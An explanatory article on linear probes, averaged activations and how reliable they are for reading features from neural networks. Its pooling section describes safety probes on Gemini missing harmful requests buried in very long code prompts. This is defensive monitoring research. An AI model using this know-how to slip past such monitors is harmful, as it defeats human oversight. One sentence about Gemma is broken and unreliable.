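# Extracting representations from neural networks with linear probes and averaged activations, and how reliable the results are

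## What it means to extract a representation

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, which carry information about the input. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, want to read that information, and so do neuroscientists who use networks as models of the brain. There are too many numbers to read one by one, so researchers reduce them, mostly in two ways. Projection multiplies each number by a weight and adds the products to get a single score. Averaging replaces a set of numbers with their mean. Researchers call either operation extracting a representation.

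### Activations and the data matrix

A neural network is made of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight learned in training, adds the products and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. Units form layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. The activations of one layer, listed in a fixed order, form a vector. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes one such vector for each token at every layer. Many image networks do the same for each position on a grid over the image.

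LLaMA-2 7B, a language model Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, each with a main vector of 4,096 numbers per token, so a twenty-token sentence produces about 2.6 million activations.

To study one layer, a researcher runs n inputs through the network, records p activations for each, and stacks them into a matrix X with n rows and p columns. Row i holds the layer's activations for input i, and column j holds unit j's activations across all the inputs. Probes, averages and similarity scores all start from this matrix. A twenty-token sentence has twenty vectors at each layer, but each row of X holds only one, so the researcher has to choose how to reduce them. Some researchers keep only the last token's vector, while others average all twenty.

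Each row of X is also a point in a p-dimensional space, called activation space or latent space. Inputs that produce similar activations lie close together. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of pictures of different cats, which tend to form a cluster.

### Features, directions and the linear representation hypothesis

A feature is a property of the input: the sentiment of a review, the truth of a statement, the presence of fur in a photograph. A direction is a vector in activation space, in other words a list of p weights, one for each unit. Projecting an activation vector x onto a direction w means computing

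w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

and the result is larger the further x lies along w. If a layer has three units and an input produces the activations (2, 0, 4), its projection onto the direction (−1, 0, 1) is −2 + 0 + 4 = 2.

The field uses these terms more loosely than they are defined here. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that interpretability papers use "feature" both for things in the world, such as the whiskers of a cat, and for things inside the network, such as a curve-detecting unit. Philosophers of mind call what a representation is about its content, and the internal state that carries the content its vehicle. Features as defined above are contents, while directions and patterns of activation are vehicles. Finding out which contents a network represents may require different methods from finding out which vehicles carry them.

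Researchers look for directions because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. The idea goes back at least to work on word vectors in 2013, but the name is newer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, and counts 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

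What the phrase means is less settled than its popularity suggests. Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, separated three things that researchers had been calling linear representation:

- Parallel differences between words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is roughly parallel to "man" minus "woman", so the shared direction can stand for sex.
- Linear predictability. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of activations into a probability, can predict whether a model's output will be in English or French.
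- Steering. Adding a certain vector to the activations changes one attribute of the output, such as its language, and leaves the other attributes alone.

Veitch's point was that nothing obvious ties these together. A network could in principle show one and lack the others. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, then proved a connection for the last step of a language model, and the core of the argument is short. At that step the model has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ(y) for every candidate next word y, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and taking logarithms gives

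log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

The right-hand side is a projection of λ onto the difference between two word vectors. If the differences for queen and king, woman and man, and all similar pairs point the same way, then the projection of λ onto their common direction linearly predicts the sex of the next word. The formula also shows how to steer the model. Adding a vector to λ raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of French over English if the vector's inner product with the sex direction is positive and its inner product with the directions of unrelated concepts is zero.

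The proof covers only the final layer, whereas most experiments find the clearest linear structure in intermediate layers. Lee and colleagues list the reason for this mismatch as an open problem. A second limit is that the direction used for prediction and the vector used for steering belong to different spaces. Park and colleagues make them coincide by choosing a special way of measuring angles, but the model's training does not single out any one way.

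*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) takes this last point further. A probe's weights and a difference between two activation vectors are both lists of p numbers, but they change differently when the units are rescaled. Suppose a layer has two units, and the probe and the difference are both (1, 1). Doubling the first unit's activation on every input and halving the weights that read it leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The difference becomes (2, 1), but the probe has to become (0.5, 1) to keep giving the same scores. The two vectors, which were identical, are now about 37 degrees apart. A cosine between a probe and a steering vector therefore depends partly on the scale of the units.

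Researchers also disagree about how widely the hypothesis holds. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. They consider the strong version false, citing work in which language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and small recurrent networks store token positions in concentric shells. Yao and colleagues count the circular feature as linear because the circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so the feature just needs two directions instead of one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) calls the concentric shells patently non-linear, but notes that nobody had yet found a non-linear representation with a demonstrated causal role in a pretrained large language model.

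The weak version has the opposite problem, because almost no result could refute it. Lee and colleagues propose replacing it with many small claims, each naming a model, a place in the model, a feature and a dataset. A feature then counts as linearly represented there if some linear map from the activations predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. One of their examples shows how much the result can depend on the way researchers define the feature. Nanda and colleagues trained probes on a network that had learned from records of Othello games. The probes reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy when predicting whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99 per cent when predicting whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

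### Projection and averaging

Projection and averaging look like different trades. A researcher who fits a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that predicts a feature from the activations of a frozen network, lets labelled data set the weights. A researcher who averages sets no weights at all, or so it seems. In fact the mean of p activations is

(1/p)x₁ + (1/p)x₂ + … + (1/p)xₚ,

which is a projection onto the direction whose every weight is 1/p. An average with fixed weights is a linear projection whose weights somebody chose before looking at the data.

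The same goes for averaging over tokens. Take a text of T tokens, each with a vector of p activations, and string the vectors together into one long vector of T × p numbers. The averaged activation of unit j is a projection of this long vector, with weight 1/T on the T entries that belong to unit j and zero everywhere else. Averaging over tokens amounts to p such projections side by side. If a researcher then trains a probe on the averaged vector, the two steps collapse into one projection of the long vector, and this projection has to give a unit the same weight at every token. A probe on averaged activations is thus a restricted probe on all of them. (The weights do depend on T, so this holds exactly for texts of one length. Taking the maximum over tokens, another common way to pool, is not linear at all.)

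An average uses weights chosen in advance, so it cannot fit noise, whereas a probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred examples easily does. But averaging over units loses differences between them that cancel out. For example, the activations (2, 0, 4) and (4, 2, 0) both have mean 2, while their projections onto (−1, 0, 1) are 2 and −4. If the feature of interest is the difference between the first and third units, it cannot be recovered from the mean.

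Averaging over examples combines the rows of X rather than its columns, and returns a vector of p numbers that can serve as a direction. To use the difference in means, a researcher averages the activations for inputs with a feature, subtracts the average for inputs without it, and projects new activations onto the result. The labels determine which rows are added and which are subtracted, so the direction comes from the data, but it isn't optimised to classify anything.

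### The framework of Sucholutsky and colleagues

Researchers in several fields use probes and averages, under different names. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023, often cited under Sucholutsky's name), more than thirty researchers from cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning propose a common vocabulary for studying representational alignment, the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. They divide a typical study into five components that the researcher controls. One of their running examples is a 2008 study in which Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared how monkeys and humans respond to pictures of objects.

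| Component | In the monkey and human study | Where projection or averaging enters |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Images of objects | |
| Systems | A macaque and a human | |
| Measurements | Electrode recordings; brain scans (fMRI) | Averaging over image positions when recording a layer |
| Embeddings | A table of distances between the responses to each pair of images | Probes and other learned linear maps; averages over feature dimensions or layers |
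| Alignment function | Rank correlation between the two tables | |

A system can be written as a function f that maps an input s to an internal state. A measurement function μ turns the states for all n inputs into a matrix X, and an embedding function φ may then transform X into something easier to compare. The alignment function δ takes two embeddings, one from each system being compared, and returns one number.

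A linear probe fits the description of an embedding function with learnable parameters. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe several similar methods. Khosla and Wehbe learned a linear readout from a network's activations to human brain responses. In another study, a learned linear map brought an image network's activations closer to human judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out. A probe for a single feature is the narrowest case. It outputs one number, and human labels take the place of the second system. The paper suggests this view of probes when it describes much of interpretability as a bridge from a network's activations to simpler spaces that people can understand.

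Two of its worked examples use averages, but in different places. Gupta and colleagues trained a model to bring images and their text descriptions into a shared space. For each image, they took the average-pooled features of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, so each row of X was already a mean over image positions. In the framework, this counts as a measurement, and the embedding step does nothing.

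The other example, by O'Connell and Chun, has more stages. People looked at photographs of natural scenes in a brain scanner, and in a separate session an eye tracker recorded where they looked. A linear regression translated each person's brain responses into the activations of an image network, which put everyone in the same space and allowed averaging across people. The researchers then averaged these brain-derived activations over the network's feature dimension and over its layers. This produced a map of the picture with one value per location, which they scored by its mean value at the points where people's eyes had rested. Averaging suited a study of where people look because it kept the locations of the responses and discarded which features had responded. The same average would have removed most of the evidence in a study of what people saw.

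Muttenthaler and colleagues put this second average under embeddings. They put the regression under embeddings in one half of the example and under measurements in the other. Under the framework, a researcher must state each step, but there is no rule for which category a given average belongs in, and the choice does not affect the mathematics.

This paper combines a survey with a framework, and it is easy to cite for more than it contains. It reports no experiment of its own on the reliability of probes or averages. Its worked examples show that researchers have averaged, but not that averaging was safe. The paper also treats the embedding step as optional. Researchers may compare the measurements as they are, and a transformation is worth adding for a reason such as noisy recordings or too many dimensions.

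Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that choices made before any probing or averaging can "radically change the results". These include which layer of a language model to record, which component within the layer, which brain region, and which instrument to use. Indirect recordings such as fMRI can also distort the information that the brain itself has available. Ideally, they write, researchers would analyse every region and component of both systems, though they concede that this is often infeasible. The choice of inputs matters as much. They cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the same neurons in the language model BERT seemed to encode song titles on one dataset and the dates of historical events on another.

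### Two standards for calling something a representation

When a probe accurately predicts a feature from a layer's activations, whether the layer represents that feature depends on the definition of "represent", and researchers use two different standards.

On the weaker standard, decoding is enough. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) explains why the decoder is usually linear. Nearly any internal state carries some information about the input. The signals leaving the retina, for instance, contain enough information to identify the object in view, but extracting that information takes elaborate further processing. A linear decoder approximates what the next stage of a brain or network could plausibly read in one step, so its success shows that the information is in a usable format, but not that any later stage uses it.

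Under the stronger standard, a pattern of activity is a representation insofar as researchers can reliably decode the expected content from it and intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way. For example, reactivating the pattern for a stimulus should produce the response to that stimulus even when the stimulus is absent. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a pragmatic view and credits it to the philosopher Rosa Cao, among others. Cao's 2022 talk, *What are representations for?*, had presented two of the underlying notions together: patterns of activation that vary with something of interest, and anything that plays a certain functional role for a user.

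Experiments have shown a gap between the standards. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports on Gemma, a Google language model, and whether an earlier gain or loss had been realized or existed only on paper.

A direction at layer 18 carried that information, including on prompts that were not used to find it. Yet moving the activations along the direction did not reliably change the model's choices between risky options. *Representation Without Control* therefore warns against treating linear decodability as an explanation.

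Information can also affect a network's answer when probes recover little of it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the tokens that covered the objects with activations from another image flipped the answer, although probes there recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from those tokens, but the same replacement no longer affected the answer.

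That second result explains why the pragmatic view requires decoding as well as intervention. An intervention can show that a state matters without showing what it represents. Baker and colleagues give an older example from biology. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small moving dark spots and drives snapping at prey, but they still debate what exactly the region represents. A probe or an average alone can meet only the weaker standard, because both use recorded activations and don't change the network.

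One objection under either standard is that a matrix with one row per input treats the recorded response as the canonical response to that input. This is a simplification for brains, whose responses change with repetition, attention, context and time. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that a single response, or an average over repeats, hides the changing role that a representation plays in the computation. A frozen artificial network avoids part of this problem because the same input gives the same activations every time. But a token's vector still depends on the text before it, and its role can change between layers. In the counting networks, the same object tokens controlled the answer in the middle layers and had no effect on it in the last layer.

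Some researchers go further and hold that intelligence lies in the continuing interaction between a system and its environment, so a fixed table of responses may be the wrong thing to study. Muttenthaler and colleagues defend studying such responses on practical grounds. They count internal responses as representations insofar as these play a representation-like role in behaviour, and they point out that making networks' representations more like human ones has improved how well the networks generalise. This argument supports the approach's usefulness but leaves open how much a static snapshot misses. They also cite a method by Ostrow and colleagues that compares how activity changes over time, which identified similarities among recurrent networks more accurately.

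## Choosing what to record and what to average over

Before training any probe, a researcher chooses the inputs, then the layer, the component within the layer, and the token or image position to record. If an input still has several vectors, the researcher reduces them to one, usually by averaging. These choices determine much of what the researcher can learn from the data matrix X, because later steps cannot restore information left out here.

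### Inputs

The standard warning about inputs concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through the model. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the final layer's 768-number vector at a marker token that BERT places before the text. Then they picked units at random and read the ten sentences that activated each one most.

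On the Quora questions, unit 221 was most active for sentences about the meaning of songs. On the Wikipedia passages, its top sentences reported events on particular dates, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, its top sentences described characters pulling things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern, but the pattern would have depended on the collection.

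Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from the top of a ranking or from a random draw. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of top sentences for single units, compared with 4 of the 29 randomly drawn sets. But both also found a pattern in 27 of the 33 sets of top sentences for random directions. A pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction encodes something in particular.

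Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to annotators' mistakes and partly to the layout of BERT's activation space. Sentences on similar topics lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region, distinct enough for a linear classifier to tell the collections apart with high accuracy. As a result, the furthest sentences in one collection are largely unrelated to those in another.

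Some directions kept their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how often particular words occurred in sentences as each unit's activation increased. The frequency rose or fell steadily for 27.0 per cent of unit-word pairs in the novels and 22.7 per cent in the Wikipedia passages. It moved the same way in both collections for only 5.9 per cent of pairs, though that is about twice what chance would produce if the collections were unrelated. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

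Even several natural datasets may not settle what a unit or direction represents, because properties of natural text occur together. A question about a song's meaning contains a title, quotation marks and the word "meaning", and unit 221 could depend on any of them. Controlled inputs, such as pairs of questions that differ only in whether they name a song or a film, can separate these properties. But controlled inputs alone are also a narrow dataset, especially if they all come from one template. It is safer to use both, because natural inputs show the range of cases in which a direction scores high, and controlled pairs show which property raises the score.

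### Layer and component

Layers near the input mostly reflect the words themselves, and layers near the output mostly reflect the model's next prediction, so researchers looking for abstract features tend to record from the middle. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used a single middle layer of Google's Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, recorded three layers spread through each of two small Google models. Recording more layers takes little extra compute, but each one adds another chance of a good result by luck, so researchers should pick the layer on one set of data and report the accuracy on another.

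Within a layer there are several things to record. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every token has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector in two ways. Its attention heads bring in information from the vectors of other tokens, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that treats each token separately, computes something new from the result. After L layers the residual stream is

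x_L = x₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + u_L,

where x₀ is the token's starting vector and u_k is everything that layer k added.

The residual stream at a token contains everything the next layer can read from that position, so it is the natural choice for detecting a feature. It doesn't show where the feature came from, so researchers record the output of a single attention head or MLP to find out. But a failed probe on one head is weak evidence that the network lacks the feature, since another head may carry the same information.

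Researchers can also record either an MLP's hidden activations or its output. Most researchers now use "neurons" to mean the hidden units. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its own activation, to the residual stream. LLaMA-2 7B has 11,008 neurons in each layer but a residual stream of only 4,096 numbers, so many different patterns of neuron activations produce the same output. Researchers who want to know which neurons were active therefore have to record the hidden activations before the MLP combines them.

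### Single neurons or whole vectors

Recording one neuron is equivalent to projecting activations onto a direction with a single non-zero weight. Until recently, most researchers considered this a poor choice. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. A famous example is a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated features. Researchers turned instead to directions across many neurons, or to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite activations as a small number of active features.

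Several results from 2026 support using single neurons as features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped present that evidence. In Cammarata's account, the cat and car neuron detects a V shape found in pictures of both.

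Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70 per cent of 500 randomly sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, had one main meaning, whereas Cammarata's team had interpreted 1.7 per cent in 2023. The blogger thezvi cautions in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not a like-for-like comparison.

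The percentages also depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata says they shift with the threshold for weak activations and with how broadly the researcher defines a concept. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines concepts too broadly and that several of its examples still mix meanings. The BERT experiment supports this objection, since its annotators found patterns along random directions too.

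A description of what a neuron's inputs have in common should at least predict when the neuron will fire. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model and gave them to a second model as a judge. The judge distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because even a vague description can rule out random text. In a harder test, the judge simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. These simulations repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

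Researchers can also define a neuron's role by what it adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", as in John the Ripper and John the evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases.

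They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. A neuron can therefore be readable without holding a whole feature, which limits its use as a detector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons selected without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. The earlier *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that, in the image network AlexNet, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons did.

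The whole vector is still the better choice for a researcher who has labelled examples and wants accuracy. Single neurons suit a researcher who has no labels or wants to know which parts of the network are involved. Small groups of neurons that fire together are a compromise between the two. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026), features built from such groups steered three families of language models better than the difference in means did.

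The BERT result still stands, because "neuron" means different things in the two debates. Unit 221 is one coordinate of BERT's final vector, and nothing in the design of a residual stream makes its individual coordinates more meaningful than other directions. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which does set those units apart from other directions. It is therefore unsurprising that BERT's units looked no more meaningful than random directions, and this result provides little evidence about MLP neurons.

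### Which token to record

In most language models, a token's vector can depend only on the text up to that point. Only the last token's vector can reflect the whole input, so many researchers record it alone. (In BERT, every token's vector can depend on text in both directions, so researchers can use a marker at the start instead.) But the model also uses the last position to predict the next word, so the vector there may depend heavily on whether the text ends in a full stop or a question mark. Recording every token avoids relying on one position, but researchers must then choose how to combine the vectors.

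### What an average removes

If n measurements contain the same signal plus independent noise with standard deviation σ, their mean contains the signal plus noise with standard deviation σ/√n. Averaging a hundred measurements therefore cuts the noise to a tenth. Averaging only helps if the signal is the same in each measurement, and what counts as noise depends on the research question.

| Average over | What it removes as noise | What it may remove as signal |
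|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Effects of particular words | Word order; features confined to a few tokens |
| Image positions | The exact placement of an object | Location; small objects |
| Units | Independent noise in each unit | Any difference between the units |
| Layers | Quirks of a single layer | The order of the computation; what late layers add |
| Repeated trials | Measurement noise, mostly in brains | Changes due to attention, learning or tiredness |

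Averaging over repeated trials matters far more in neuroscience than in work on artificial networks. Repeated runs of a frozen network differ only by rounding, so there is no noise to remove. The nearest equivalent is averaging over paraphrases of a text, which removes the effect of the wording. This would be a mistake in a study of the wording, such as one on politeness.

Averages over layers have a less obvious bias. The residual stream after each layer still contains everything that earlier layers added, so the mean over layers 1 to L is

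x₀ + u₁ + ((L − 1)/L) u₂ + … + (1/L) u_L.

Averaging the residual stream over all L layers counts the first layer's contribution in full and the last layer's at 1/L, or about 3 per cent in a model with 32 layers. A feature that emerges only in late layers therefore almost vanishes from the average. Averaging also assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer, but earlier studies had suggested that it doesn't. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes averaging the residual stream more defensible. Their finding doesn't support averaging hidden activations across layers, because neurons with the same index in different layers are otherwise unrelated.

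### Averaging first or projecting first

Suppose a text has T tokens with vectors x₁ to x_T, and a probe has the weights w. The researcher can average the vectors and project the result, or project each vector and average the scores. For a linear score both give the same number:

w · [(x₁ + … + x_T)/T] = (w · x₁ + … + w · x_T)/T.

Suppose a linear probe has weights (−1, 0, 1) and two tokens have activations (2, 0, 4) and (4, 2, 0). The mean activation is (3, 1, 2), and its projection onto the weights gives a score of −1. The tokens' separate scores are 2 and −4, which also average to −1. A researcher who has trained a probe on averaged activations can therefore apply it to single tokens to see which of them produced the score.

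The equality fails when a step is nonlinear. Taking the maximum of each unit gives (4, 2, 4), which projects to 0, but the maximum of the two scores is 2. The equality also requires fixed weights, and training on single tokens generally produces different weights than training on averages, even from the same texts.

### Dilution and cancellation

A probe for malicious requests might give five tokens a score of 10 each and every other token a score of 0. In a 20-token text, the mean score is 50/20 = 2.5. If the same five tokens appear in a 100-token text, the mean is 50/100 = 0.5. With a threshold of 1, the probe would flag the short text but miss the long one.

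Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point, because real tokens don't score exactly 0. Add independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 to every token's score. The noise in the mean is then about 1.1 for the short text and 0.5 for the long one. The signal is 2.2 times the noise in the short text but no larger than the noise in the long one. In general, when k tokens out of T score s, the ratio of signal to noise is

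ks/(σ√T).

Suppose k of a text's T tokens carry a signal of strength s, and every token has independent noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging over all the tokens gives a signal-to-noise ratio of ks/(σ√T). If k stays fixed, this ratio falls as the text gets longer. If every token carries the signal, k equals T and the ratio becomes s√T/σ, which rises with length. Averaging over tokens therefore works well for detecting the language or topic of a document, but badly for detecting one harmful sentence inside it.

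A mean can also be zero when the feature is strong everywhere it occurs, because positive and negative values cancel. For example, an edge detector that scans a picture from left to right might give +1 where light turns to dark and −1 where dark turns to light. A dark bar on a white wall then scores +1 along its left edge and −1 along its right edge, so the average over all positions is 0, the same as for a blank wall. Similarly, if a review praises the acting and condemns the plot, a sentiment probe's mean score may match that of a review with no opinions. Setting negative activations to zero before averaging, as the image network ResNet-50 does, prevents cancellation within a single unit, but a probe with both positive and negative weights can still cancel one position against another.

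Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in each run of their language model, and its prediction error, measured as loss, rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Averaging over tokens mixes these few activations with many that hardly matter. If a neuron's positive and negative activations have different functions, they also partly cancel in the average.

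### Alternatives to the mean

The simplest remedy for dilution is to take the highest token score in the text. In the example above, that score is 10 whatever the text's length. A smoother alternative is to take the highest average over a sliding window of, say, ten tokens. If the five tokens are next to each other, the result is 5 in both texts. A third option is an exponential moving average, in which each new value is half the current token's score plus half the previous value. The text's score is the peak of this average, which is about 9.7 after the five tokens.

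Attention pooling learns from data which tokens should count. A probe with one attention head has two weight vectors, q and v. It scores each token as v · x_t and then takes a weighted average of these scores, with token weights

a_t = exp(q · x_t) / [exp(q · x₁) + … + exp(q · x_T)].

The token weights are positive and sum to 1. If q is zero, they are all equal and the probe returns the ordinary mean. A probe with several heads adds up their results.

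Kramár and colleagues compared such designs on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts and set the alarm thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on very long ones. To make long attacks, they placed a harmful request before, after or between large amounts of code. Their long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. MultiMax, one of their new designs, takes the highest token score for each of several heads and adds these scores together.

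| Way of pooling | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
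| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

The first two rows give the clearest evidence of dilution, because both methods train a linear probe on the mean and differ only in how they combine token scores afterwards. Changing the pooling cut the share of missed long attacks from 99.1 to 1.7 per cent but produced many more false alarms. The other designs first pass the activations through a small MLP, which may account for part of their advantage over the mean.

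Attention pooling also dilutes the signal, because its weights have to sum to 1. Suppose q · x is 5 higher for the five relevant tokens than for all the others, so each relevant token gets about 148 times the weight of any other. Together, the five receive 98 per cent of the total weight in a text of 20 tokens, but only 0.07 per cent in a text of a million. Training can fix this by widening the gap, as the fourth row shows, but long prompts made training 22 times as expensive.

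Kramár and colleagues say they introduced MultiMax because attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts. In their main results, however, attention probes raised no false alarms and missed 87.9 per cent of attacks.

Taking the maximum has the opposite problem, because every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless token has a one in a million chance of exceeding the threshold, and tokens are independent, a 1,000-token prompt has about a one in a thousand chance of triggering a false alarm. For a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the chance is 59 per cent. Averaging over windows of neighbouring tokens lowers this risk. Kramár and colleagues chose the windowed attention probe for their further experiments. Two of their other new designs had a slightly lower overall error, but the differences were not statistically significant.

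On ordinary datasets, where training and test texts are alike, the choice makes less difference and the best option depends on the data. EleutherAI compared mean, last-token and attention probes on two groups of text classification tasks. The mean generally beat the last token in the first group, which included news topics, banking queries and product reviews, but the reverse was true in the second, a collection called Neurons in a Haystack. Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat the mean in the first group, while those with one head had mixed results. In the second group, even one head was enough to beat the mean, but eight heads were not clearly better than the last token.

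That last result seems odd, because EleutherAI's attention probes should be able to match last-token probes. They also learn a preference for early or late tokens, and a strong enough preference for late ones turns them into last-token probes. But training doesn't always find the best weights, and the training method affects simpler probes too. Mean probes improved when EleutherAI switched from AdamW, a common training algorithm for neural networks, to LBFGS, an older optimisation method that suits small problems. If a comparison trains one kind of probe well and another badly, researchers can easily mistake the resulting difference for an effect of pooling.

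## Finding a direction with a trained probe or a difference of averages

After recording and pooling, each input has one vector x of p activations. The researcher adds a label y for the feature, such as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and looks for a direction w along which inputs with the feature score higher than inputs without it. A trained probe finds w by minimising prediction errors, while the difference in means just subtracts the average x of inputs without the feature from the average x of inputs with it. The two methods can give very different directions even on the same data.

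### Training a linear probe

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes to study how the layers of image networks prepare data for the final classification. The paper compares a probe to a thermometer because it measures activations without changing them. In ResNet-50, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99 per cent of images. The error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31 per cent after the last block.

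Fitting a probe takes five steps:

1. Label the inputs.
2. Split them into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
3. Standardise each unit, using its mean and standard deviation in the training set.
4. Fit the weights on the training set once for each of several penalty strengths, and keep the strength that does best on the validation set.
5. Report the score on the test set.

The split between training and test data has to keep related examples together. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, recorded a vector at every token while a language model reasoned its way to an answer. They then copied each vector into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question without reasoning, and labeled the vector by whether the second run gave the right answer. Vectors from one chain of reasoning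 resemble each other, so a random split would have put near-copies of the training examples in the test set. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore split the data by question.

Only 17 per cent of the vectors from one of their models had a positive label, so a probe that always predicted a negative label would have been 83 per cent accurate. They reported the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of accuracy. The AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so it is 0.5 at chance and needs no threshold. Their probes had an average AUROC of 0.84 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 on Qwen 2.5 7B across 25 tasks.

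For a yes-or-no feature, the usual probe is logistic regression, in which

P(y = 1) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(w · x + b))],

and training looks for the w and b that minimise

−(1/n) Σ [y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)] + λ‖w‖².

The first term is large when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The second penalizes large weights, and the researcher chooses its strength λ. Alain and Bengio noted that this kind of problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

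For a feature with a numerical value, researchers use ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus the same kind of penalty. If X is the matrix of activations and y the list of labels, both with their means subtracted, the solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. No iterative training is necessary. Ridge regression also works on yes-or-no labels coded as 1 and 0, and it is often the quickest way to a first result.

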